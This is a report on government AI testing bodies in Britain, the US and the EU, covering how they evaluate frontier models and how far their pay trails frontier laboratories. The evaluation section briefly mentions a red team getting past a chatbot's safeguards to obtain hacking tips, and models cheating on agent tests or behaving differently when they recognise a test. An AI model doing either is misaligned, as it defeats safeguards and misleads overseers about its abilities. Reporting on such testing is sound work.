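# Government pay gaps and the scarcity of qualified AI evaluators

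## Who tests AI models for governments and what the work requires

A government AI evaluator tests AI models, mainly to find out what harm they could help someone do. The job is only a few years old. Britain and the United States each set up a testing body in 2023, and according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article of May 2026, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. These bodies mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The companies that build them, known as frontier laboratories and including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, want many of the same specialists and pay them far more.

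Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the federal standards agency NIST and has changed its name twice. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### One test, from access to report

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Governments put particular weight on pre-deployment testing, done before a model's release, because the developer can still change the model or hold it back. For example, a government might want to know how much a model due for release in a few weeks would help a criminal break into a company's network.

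Neither AISI nor CAISI can force a laboratory to provide a model for testing, so officials must negotiate which version they get, for how many days, whether it has the safeguards that customers will encounter, and who sees the results. Time is usually short. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, when no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks American developers for up to 30 days' access to models that pass a classified threshold of cyber ability. AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies trained their models, according to The Star. Negotiators therefore need policy judgement and enough technical knowledge to tell whether the access offered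 is useful.

The evaluators then choose which threat to test. "Cyber attack" is too broad, so they have to decide who the attacker is, what that person can already do with a search engine and some time, and which stage of the attack the model might make easier. This takes knowledge of how real intrusions work and of which findings would lead a minister to act. Each institute's remit narrows the choice. CAISSI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The AI Security Institute has a longer list on its website, which includes whether models can influence people's views, carry out AI research by themselves or evade human control.

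Then the team builds tasks. One of AISI's is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A security specialist has to make the simulation realistic, and a software engineer has to make it run the same way every time and score itself. Scoring is harder than it sounds, because a plain "fail" would hide the ability of a model that completes 25 steps and then stalls. CAISSI's Frontier Assessment team is researching how to measure partial progress on hard tasks, among other topics. In biology and chemistry, the team cannot let a model direct dangerous work, so specialists have to design harmless substitutes and debate how much success on them proves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects CAISSI to build many of these tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have the expertise.

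IFP also expects a finished set of tests to last many years before it needs major updates, which looks optimistic. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could already complete the 32-step attack much faster than a human expert, and a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes them.

The quality of the result depends heavily on the next step, elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and software built around it. A model that only answers questions in a chat window may fail the network attack, while the same model may succeed with a command line, a place to keep notes and the chance to retry. IFP points out that finding the best arrangement takes experiment, and that running a standard test once is not enough. This is hands-on machine-learning engineering. Its difficulty matters because a low score can reflect either a weak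 model or weak evaluators, and the team cannot tell which from the score alone. An under-skilled team will therefore tend to report that a model is safer than it is.

Testing safeguards is a related job with its own specialists. At AISI, computer scientist Xander Davies leads a red team, a group that simulates attacks on AI systems. In spring 2026, the team got past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

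After the runs, people read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and every command it gave, and can be hundreds of pages long. According to IFP, readers check such things as whether the model solved the problem by brute force, or failed because the question itself was flawed. They also need to watch for cheating on agent evaluations, which CAISI's researchers have written about, and for signs that the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it, which AISI studies. A reader who knows only security may miss those signs, while one who knows only machine learning may not see that an odd-looking detour is what a good hacker would have tried.

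Evaluators first need statistics to interpret the scores. If the model completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a model that usually fails can be dangerous. At a true rate of 30%, a criminal who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Evaluators must then ask whether the task measures the ability it stands for (construct validity) and whether success on it predicts success against a real company (predictive validity). One way to find out is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. CAISSI's Applied Systems team does this kind of work, although its examples concern productivity. The methods are still unsettled. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI published technical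 guidance in October 2026 on the gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models.

In the last step, someone writes the report and decides who receives it. The laboratory normally hears first. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told The New York Times. AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies. In June 2026 the US administration stopped the testing unit from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The report's author again needs policy judgement, and must be able to explain a 7-to-65% range to a reader who wanted a yes-or-no answer.

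### Why few people can do all of it

Training in security or biology does not teach people how to get the most out of a language model, and machine-learning engineers lack training in those fields. Elicitation skills also go out of date, because each generation of models responds to different handling, and laboratory employees work with the newest models first. Outsiders cannot learn these skills just by reading, because competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier abilities secret, as IFP points out.

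Several senior people at these government units have led teams at AI companies. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer described in summer 2026 as the American unit's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

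An agency can divide the necessary skills among specialists such as biologists, engineers and statisticians, and CAISSI is organised roughly that way. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page lists six teams: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. But elicitation and transcript reading are hard to divide this way. The engineer has to know which failures are worth fixing, and the security specialist has to know what the model might do with a better tool. If neither understands the other's subject, they will spend much of a short testing window explaining things to each other. Each team therefore needs at least a few people who know two fields. This matters most in small agencies, where losing one such person can leave nobody able to run a test in a given subject from end to end.

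### AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023. It has no regulatory power. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department in July 2026. A minister then told the House of Lords that AISI would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer, worried that the wider reorganisation would take twelve months, "an eternity in AI". On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting.

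The American unit began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, while keeping it inside NIST (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces this campaign to a speech of July 2025. NIST's careers page, last updated one day after the order, uses the name CAISSI, short for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order is almost certainly the reason for the new name, though NIST has not said so explicitly.

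CAISSI's work relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It also assesses foreign models, and NIST records that in April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. NIST has CAISSI lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and work with the Departments of Defense and Energy, the intelligence agencies and others on test methods and assessments. The White House's June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives other agencies leading roles in the rules for secure deployment, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA. The NSA's director sets the standard for the classified cyber assessment and decides which models meet it.

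The unit has had trouble keeping a head. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, which left NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in charge. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the unit's staff to also report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared for the unit's independence, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it money.

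Only the AI Office can compel companies to act. Since August 2026, companies have had to comply with its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to a model. After the revelations about Mythos, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", but this description doesn't show how many have worked on a frontier model.

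| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, since July 2026 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce; reports to NIST's director (September 2026) | European Commission |
| All staff | Probably 110 or more (first half of 2026, estimate) | Probably 30 to 40 (summer 2026, estimate) | More than 140 (between April and August 2026) |
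| Technical staff | More than 100 (before July 2026) | No published figure | Most of the 40-plus in the AI safety unit (between April and August 2026) |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, about $88 million (before July 2026) | $10 million (November 2026) | No separate figure |

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had "roughly 100 employees", but the institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper's figure probably covers only the technical staff. IFP puts the ratio of technical to support staff at bodies like AISI between 6 to 1 and 10 to 1, which would add at least 10 to 17 people. The best available evidence of CAISI's size is Transformer's report that AISI had more than three times as many staff. That implies 30 to 40 people at CAISI, or five or six per team if they are spread evenly across its six teams.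 The number may be lower now, since the Associated Press mentions departures and NIST's careers page shows none of the teams hiring.

Press accounts of the budget gap also differ, from about six to one to about eight to one, because they count different American money. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan period ended with that fiscal year. For 2027 the president requested $27 million, well short of what IFP's costed plan for a larger unit would need. The British figures, £240 million in Civil Service World's *Spending Review* report and £360 million in The New York Times, are totals for several years.

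### How large the pool is

On the figures above, the three bodies have fewer than 200 technical staff in total. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who do comparable work at the frontier laboratories, and making one would be hard because safety evaluation and ordinary product development use many of the same skills. An engineer who builds software around a model to win customers, for example, does much of the same work as an elicitation specialist. There are therefore more possible recruits than people with "safety" in their job titles, and more employers who want them.

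The limited evidence available concerns growth. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, a specialist named Wallich argues that safety headcount and investment at public institutions do not keep pace with private AI research and development. Wallich manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Wallich and a colleague also developed training at AISI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. It gives them a basic understanding of what frontier models can do, which should help them read evaluation reports but does not prepare them to run the tests.

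## How much less public agencies pay than frontier laboratories

A machine-learning researcher who joined AISI in the summer of 2026 could expect a salary of about £90,000, or roughly $120,000. Over the same summer Anthropic spent money on its staff, from researchers to salespeople, at a rate of almost $1.3 million per person per year. The two figures measure different things: one is the salary for a particular job, and the other is a company-wide average cost that consists mostly of shares. Correcting for this shrinks the gap a good deal for some people and removes it for others. For a specialist who holds a laboratory offer, the gap usually remains in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. (Conversions here use £1 = $1.33 and €1 = $1.18.)

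### What the agencies offer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its pay scale in its job adverts. Technical staff join at one of five levels, and at each level the salary combines a civil service base with a technical allowance that raises the total above ordinary government pay. The newest scale comes from AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an open call for cyber specialists in late 2026. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert from earlier that year, lists an employer pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, whereas British law requires most employers to contribute only 3%. The last column below applies the 28.97% rate to the newer base salaries.

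| AISI level | Salary | Base part | Allowance part | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | about £11,800 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | about £14,100 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | about £18,300 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | about £22,200 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 | about £22,200 |

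The allowance raises take-home pay but doesn't count towards the pension. At Level 7 it makes up 47% of the £145,000 salary, so the pension contribution is about £22,000. It would be £42,000 if the same rate applied to the whole salary.

Few applicants are likely to be paid at the top of the scale. The earlier advert, which closed on 7 June 2026, was for researchers and engineers to study whether evaluations stay reliable as models become harder to read. The institute wanted a strong record of relevant work and, from scientists, hands-on research with large language models. The advert listed all five levels, but the institute expected to hire at Level 4, "potentially L5 for exceptional candidates", so most successful applicants would earn £85,000 to £95,000.

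The American unit's minimum salary is higher, and its maximum is about the same. In December 2025 it advertised for a research scientist to design and run evaluations at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The range was the same for posts in Washington and San Francisco, although a salary near the bottom of it buys much less in San Francisco.

Salaries at the EU AI Office are lower on paper. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that recent posts paid between $55,000 and $120,000, with minimal tax. Senior posts pay more. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) put the basic salary for that role, which required at least 15 years of professional experience, at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or $191,000 to $212,000 a year.

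EU salaries are worth more than they look because staff pay a tax to the EU on them instead of national income tax. Suppose an official keeps 75% of a $120,000 salary, while an employee of a private firm in Brussels keeps 55%. The firm would have to pay about $164,000 a year, or $44,000 more, for its employee to take home the same $90,000. These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones depend on salary and family circumstances. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but that "they don't compete" with what AI experts command.

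The top salaries at the three agencies are similar, at $193,000 for AISI's Level 7, $195,200 for the American post and around $200,000 for the European adviser.

### What the laboratories pay

Anthropic had to disclose its staff costs because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November 2026, it amended its prospectus to add unaudited results for July to September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Based on that filing, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or $1.28 million a year.

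Most of this cost is share-based pay, which made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report on the filing. Annualized and divided among 5,300 employees, that is about $830,000 each. The remaining $450,000 or so covers benefits and employer payroll taxes as well as salaries and bonuses, so the average employee's cash pay is lower than that. The 5,300 is the headcount on the last day of the quarter. Anthropic was growing quickly, so it probably had fewer staff on average over the three months, and the true cost per head was somewhat higher.

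OpenAI's British subsidiary, which is in the same city as AISI, employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, according to company accounts reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Wages and salaries came to £87.3 million, or about £794,000 each, and share awards to £168 million, or about £1.5 million each. AISI's highest salary is less than a fifth of the subsidiary's average cash pay. Not all of these employees did work similar to an evaluator's, since the subsidiary sells OpenAI's products as well as doing research.

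The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* gives figures for two kinds of job, which are more useful than averages. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive total compensation (salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares) of twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. If the cap is $195,200, the top salary in the American advert, those multiples come to about $390,000 and $976,000. The federation was arguing for a new national laboratory that could pay more than the civil service, so it had a reason to choose striking numbers. But both are below Anthropic's average cost per employee a year or so later, which suggests that they are conservative estimates for 2026.

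The $10 million that Congress gives the American unit would cover about eight employees for a year at Anthropic's average cost, and AISI's yearly £66 million would cover about 28 people at OpenAI's London subsidiary. Matching laboratory pay across a whole testing body would therefore require a budget many times larger than any government has offered.

### Why salary alone understates the gap

Job adverts usually give a base salary, the part of laboratory pay closest to government pay. Most of the difference comes from equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the employer. A laboratory typically promises a new employee a fixed number of shares that vest in stages, often over four years. The employee owns the shares once they vest, and loses any unvested shares by leaving early. Ynet's *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* reported that Jacob Coxon,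 a researcher at Anthropic, resigned two months before some of his options and shares were due to vest and apparently gave them up.

Under the usual accounting rules, a company values a share award on the day it grants it and spreads that cost over the vesting period, but the amount an employee receives depends on the share price on the day the shares vest. If an engineer is granted $400,000 of shares vesting over four years and the price then triples, the company still records $100,000 a year, while the engineer receives $300,000 a year. So for staff who joined a fast-growing company early, even the large figures above may understate what they receive. If the share price fell, the accounts would overstate it.

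Government pay also has parts that a simple comparison of salaries misses. A fair formula for the yearly gap therefore has six terms:

**yearly gap = (laboratory salary + bonus + yearly vested equity) − (public salary + allowance + value of pension and tax advantages)**

Of the public terms, the allowance applies mainly at AISI and the tax advantage mainly at the AI Office. A person comparing offers would also subtract any laboratory pension contribution from the value of the public pension.

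### Two careers over four years

The example below is American because the federation's multiples are American and the federal advert covered posts in San Francisco. A junior engineer with a new PhD chooses between about $121,000 a year, the bottom of the federal range, and a laboratory package of $390,000. A senior researcher chooses between $195,000, near the top of the federal range, and $975,000 at a laboratory.

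The example rests on several assumptions. The federal pension is worth more than the laboratory's by 20% of salary. The junior engineer's laboratory package is half cash and half shares. The senior researcher's package is 65% shares, the same proportion as in Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026. Pay at both employers stays level for four years, and a quarter of the original share grant vests each year.

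The starting share price is $83, the price at which Anthropic (2026) sold shares in its public offering that November. The junior engineer's $780,000 grant is therefore about 9,400 shares, of which 2,350 vest each year. In the flat case, each year's shares are worth $195,000. In the halved case, the price drops to $41.50 soon after the engineer joins and stays there, so each year's shares are worth about $97,500. The senior researcher's grant, worth $2.54 million at the start, is about 30,600 shares.

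| | Junior engineer | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory salary and bonus, per year | $195,000 | $340,000 |
| Shares vesting per year at $83 | $195,000 | $635,000 |
| Public salary, per year | $121,000 | $195,000 |
| Value of public pension, per year | $24,000 | $39,000 |
| **Yearly gap, price flat** | **$245,000** | **$741,000** |
| **Yearly gap, price halved** | **$147,500** | **$423,500** |
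| Four-year gap, price flat | $980,000 | $2.96 million |
| Four-year gap, price halved | $590,000 | $1.69 million |

In cash pay alone, the junior engineer's gap is $74,000 a year, less than a third of the $245,000 in the table. The senior researcher's gap is $145,000, about a fifth of the full figure.

Halving the share price cuts the gap by about 40% for both the junior engineer and the senior researcher, and the price would have to fall by roughly 60% to halve the gap. If the shares became worthless on the first day, the junior engineer would still earn $50,000 a year more at the laboratory, and the senior researcher $106,000 more. Someone who dislikes risk, or who cannot easily sell the shares, might value each dollar of equity at fifty cents when comparing offers, which gives the same figures as a halved price even if the price stays flat. This discount matters more at OpenAI than at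 Anthropic, because OpenAI has no public listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that it would not list that year. If the share price doubled, the junior engineer's gap would grow by $195,000 a year.

Non-profit evaluators fall between the two. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, is not bound by civil service pay scales, but it has no shares to offer. A non-profit that matched the cash part of the laboratory packages above would pay the junior engineer $195,000, which is $50,000 more than the government job is worth and half of the laboratory package. The senior researcher would get $340,000, about a third of the laboratory's $975,000. Non-profits can therefore come close to laboratories for people early in their careers who put little value on equity, but they fall well behind for senior people even when they offer high salaries.

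The formula gives a much larger result for someone who already works at a laboratory. Suppose the junior engineer joined two years ago and the share price has since risen fourfold. The shares that vest this year are then worth $780,000 instead of $195,000, and moving to the federal post would cost the engineer about $830,000 in one year. Agencies most want people who have handled the newest models, and after a boom in share prices those people have the most to lose by leaving. Conflict-of-interest rules may also require them to sell shares they already own.

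### How well the comparison holds up

The best-known pay packages don't show what ordinary staff earn. Ynet reported that the researcher Andrew Tulloch left Meta less than a year after joining on a package reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $1.5 billion would cover nearly 1,200 employees for a year. Company averages include such people, so the median employee (half the staff are paid more and half less) almost certainly receives less than the average.

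A few very large pay packages can raise average pay well above typical pay without accounting for the whole gap with public agencies. If the best-paid 5% of Anthropic's staff cost $10 million a year each, the other 5,000 or so would still cost about $820,000 each. If ten people at OpenAI's London subsidiary took half of the £258 million, the other hundred would still average £1.3 million. For that hundred to average £300,000, the ten would have to receive about £23 million each. That is possible in a year of record-breaking offers, so the £2.3 million average is not a safe estimate of typical pay. The averages also include sales, legal and office staff, who probably earn less than researchers. Including them would lower the averages, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

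A salary range states what an employer may offer, and most people are paid somewhere inside it. Taking £145,000 as the pay for AISI's June 2026 research post would overstate the likely offer by at least £50,000. Laboratories' advertised base ranges understate total pay because they leave out equity. Both errors make the pay gap look smaller than it is.

The pay gap would be smaller in London if laboratories paid less there, as people often assume technology companies do. If a London laboratory paid 30% less than the packages above, the junior engineer would receive $273,000 and the senior researcher about $683,000. At AISI, salary and pension together are worth about £104,000 ($138,000) at Level 4 and about $222,000 at Level 7. The gaps would then be about $135,000 and $460,000 a year, compared with $245,000 and $741,000 in the American case. However, OpenAI's accounts don't support the assumption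 of lower pay in London, since its staff there cost more than twice as much per head as Anthropic's staff worldwide. That probably reflects a small office with a high proportion of senior people more than a London premium. AISI also competes with employers abroad, because its recruits can move to California.

The formula applies only to people who could have had the laboratory job, and many evaluators could not. A biologist who designs harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments, or a researcher who interviews officials about risk, may be choosing between an agency and a university. Transformer described the AI Office's salaries as decent by academic standards, so an agency may pay such people more than their next best job.

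Suppose an agency hires ten people. Three turned down laboratory offers that paid $245,000 a year more than the agency does, and the other seven would otherwise have taken jobs that paid $20,000 a year less. The average recruit gives up about $60,000 a year, while the median recruit gains $20,000. The agency's main difficulty is with the three, who are likely to be the engineers who can get the most out of a model in a short test and who can leave at any time for a much higher salary. An agency may therefore have a severe shortage in the roles that are hardest to fill even if its recruits give up little pay on average.

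### Whether the gap has grown

The clearest evidence covers 2024 to 2026, and all of it points to a wider gap. Advertised salaries at the AI Security Institute (AISI) did not change. Its 2025 advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* gives the same totals at every level as the late-2026 scale, from £65,000 to £145,000. Only the split between base salary and allowance changed. At Level 7, the base salary rose from £68,770 to £76,475 and the allowance fell by the same amount, which adds about £2,200 a year to the employer's pension contribution at the 28.97% rate. Inflation reduced what the unchanged salaries could buy.

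OpenAI's spending on its British staff rose over the same period, from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million in 2025. Much of the increase came from hiring, but 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, found that pay per person also more than doubled. The average OpenAI employee in Britain cost about 16 times AISI's top salary of £145,000 in 2025, up from less than 8 times the same figure in 2024.

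Anthropic's filing allows a similar check. The company spent $3.152 billion on staff in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That implies it spent about $538 million in the first half of 2025. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and was growing, so it spent at most $572,000 per employee in that half. In the first half of 2026 it had no more than 5,300 employees, so it spent at least $595,000 per employee. The actual increase must be larger than the difference between these figures, because the first is an upper limit and the second a lower limit.

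Anthropic's pay bill grew mainly in shares, which governments cannot match. Between the two half-years, its share-based pay rose by $1.9 billion and its cash pay by $510 million. Anthropic linked both increases to its larger workforce. Because shares make up so much of the pay, a fall in AI company valuations would narrow the gap again, as in the halved case, even if no agency raised salaries.

The companies can also afford much higher pay than they could when governments set up the first testing bodies. In 2023 Anthropic's staff costs were more than twice its revenue, IT之家 reported, but in the first nine months of 2026 they were 15% of it. Anthropic could have raised everyone's pay by half and still kept staff costs below a quarter of revenue. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Rijo attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice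 and a $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme.

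## Why public pay is capped and how agencies pay above the scale

A laboratory that is losing engineers can raise their pay within weeks, but a public agency usually cannot, because its engineers share a pay scale with thousands of people in unrelated jobs, and a legislature or finance ministry controls the top of that scale. Britain and the United States make exceptions for scarce specialists, while the EU makes almost none. Without a personal decision by the US president, these exceptions allow an AI testing body to pay a salary of at most about $289,000. That is less than a third of the $975,000 package of the senior laboratory researcher in the earlier example.

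### The American ceiling

The General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each, sets pay for most white-collar federal employees. The duties of a post determine its grade, and employees move up the steps mainly through years of service, so pay depends little on what a particular person could earn elsewhere. The government adds a supplement for expensive cities, then caps the total at a rate from the separate scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees, which keeps most staff from earning more than the people who run their departments.

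The cap for 2025 was $195,200, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. In Washington that year, steps 6 through 10 of grade 15 all paid this amount, so a specialist at step 6 could not earn more by moving up the remaining steps.

NIST has run its own pay system since the late 1980s. It replaces the General Schedule's 15 grades with a few wide bands and ties raises to performance. A CAISI advert for an evaluator on the Frontier Assessment team covers the top two bands, ZP-IV and ZP-V. Applicants for ZP-V need a year's experience at the level of grade 14. Wide bands let a manager start a strong recruit near the top and reward good work quickly. They do not raise the pay cap, since the range in the unit's December 2025 advert ended at the same $195,200.

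NIST issued the Frontier Assessment advert under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. Managers don't have to rank the applicants or give preference to veterans. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has authorised direct hiring for technical AI jobs through 2028. Direct hiring makes it easier to choose a person but doesn't change what the agency can offer. The America First Policy Institute considers attracting suitable candidates the harder problem.

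To pay more than the ordinary cap, a federal agency has four main routes.

| Route | Posts it can cover | Highest pay (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses on top of salary | Any post that qualifies | 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval; $250,600 in total |
| Senior scientific posts | A number that OPM sets | $207,500 or $225,700, depending on the agency |
| Critical position pay | 800 across the government | $250,600, or more with the president's approval |
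| NIST's critical technical experts | 15 across NIST | About $289,000 |

Bonuses help least at the top of the pay scale. A 50% bonus on a $195,200 salary would be $97,600, but the limit on total pay cuts it to $55,400, or about 28% of salary. An employee earning $121,000 could receive the full 50%, or $60,500, which would close about a quarter of the junior engineer's yearly pay gap with a laboratory. The agency must pay for bonuses from its existing budget.

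Senior scientific posts are permanent jobs for researchers who do not manage large teams. Critical position pay is for jobs that need exceptional expertise and that an agency cannot fill at normal rates. Both require approval from outside the agency, either for each post or for a small batch. This process suits a national laboratory looking for one eminent physicist better than a testing unit that needs a dozen engineers.

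The most useful route for CAISSI is the authority Congress gave NIST in the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 275* allows the commerce secretary to appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff without regard to the usual hiring and pay laws. Their basic pay can go up to the vice president's official salary, which was about $289,000 in 2025. At that rate, the senior researcher's yearly gap with a laboratory would fall from $741,000 to about $628,000, counting the larger pension.

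The number of posts is the bigger limitation. NIST can appoint at most 15 people this way across the whole agency, which also works on subjects such as computer chips and quantum technology. If CAISSI received all 15 places, they would cover between a third and a half of its estimated staff. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the power to grant these salaries belongs to the commerce secretary and NIST's director. The authority expires on 9 August 2027, and the law does not specify what happens to the salaries after that, which could concern a candidate weighing an offer in late 2026.

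### What Congress proposed in 2026

Members of Congress proposed several changes to NIST's authority in 2026. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would raise the number of experts from 15 to 30 and extend the authority to 30 December 2035.

*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would remove both the limit of 15 and the expiry date. It would also give the AI testing unit its own authority to hire any number of experts, with a budget of up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

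Both proposals would keep the pay ceiling at the vice president's salary. They concern how many people can earn $289,000, and a laboratory could still outbid each of those offers. Some special hiring powers don't include higher pay. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the same draft would let the Labor Department appoint up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring process, but at grade 15 pay.

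Obernolte's narrower bill made the most formal progress. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the unit a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. The vote was 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the sum to $100 million and another to remove the cap on critical technical experts. He called the $20 million "insufficient" but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right budget or number of experts.

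The America First Policy Institute proposes copying a Pentagon programme instead. An agency head could hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and pay them above the normal range for comparable posts. Only this proposal could raise evaluators' pay above the vice president's salary, depending on how Congress wrote the limit on the extra payments.

### Britain's technical talent allowance

British departments set their own pay for staff below the senior civil service, grade by grade, within limits that the Cabinet Office and the Treasury issue each year. A department that wants to exceed those limits has to make a business case to them.

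The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays above the civil service scale by adding an allowance to the base salary, without changing the recruit's grade. In a 2025 AISI advert, the top package of £145,000 combined a base salary of £68,770 with a larger "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* says that the allowance is part of each paycheque and that staff can spend it as they like. For the government, the split means that the base salary can follow the ordinary scale, and other officials in the same grade gain no automatic claim to the extra money.

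The split also let AISI raise base salaries in 2026 without raising total pay. The totals for Levels 4 to 6 are the same as in an advert from May 2024, when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, so the scale has not changed for about two and a half years. Ordinary officials received the pay rises of that period in full.

AISI does not seem to have published who approves the allowance. Its job adverts suggest that the decision involves several parts of government. The AI Safety Institute advertised for a head of talent comfortable "navigating Treasury processes and central HR frameworks". The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, an advert from mid-2026, describes work with senior people in the institute, its department and the rest of government. Most likely, the department and the Treasury agreed to the scheme as a whole, and AISI's managers decide where each recruit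 falls within it. The prime minister's office has probably taken over the department's part since the department closed.

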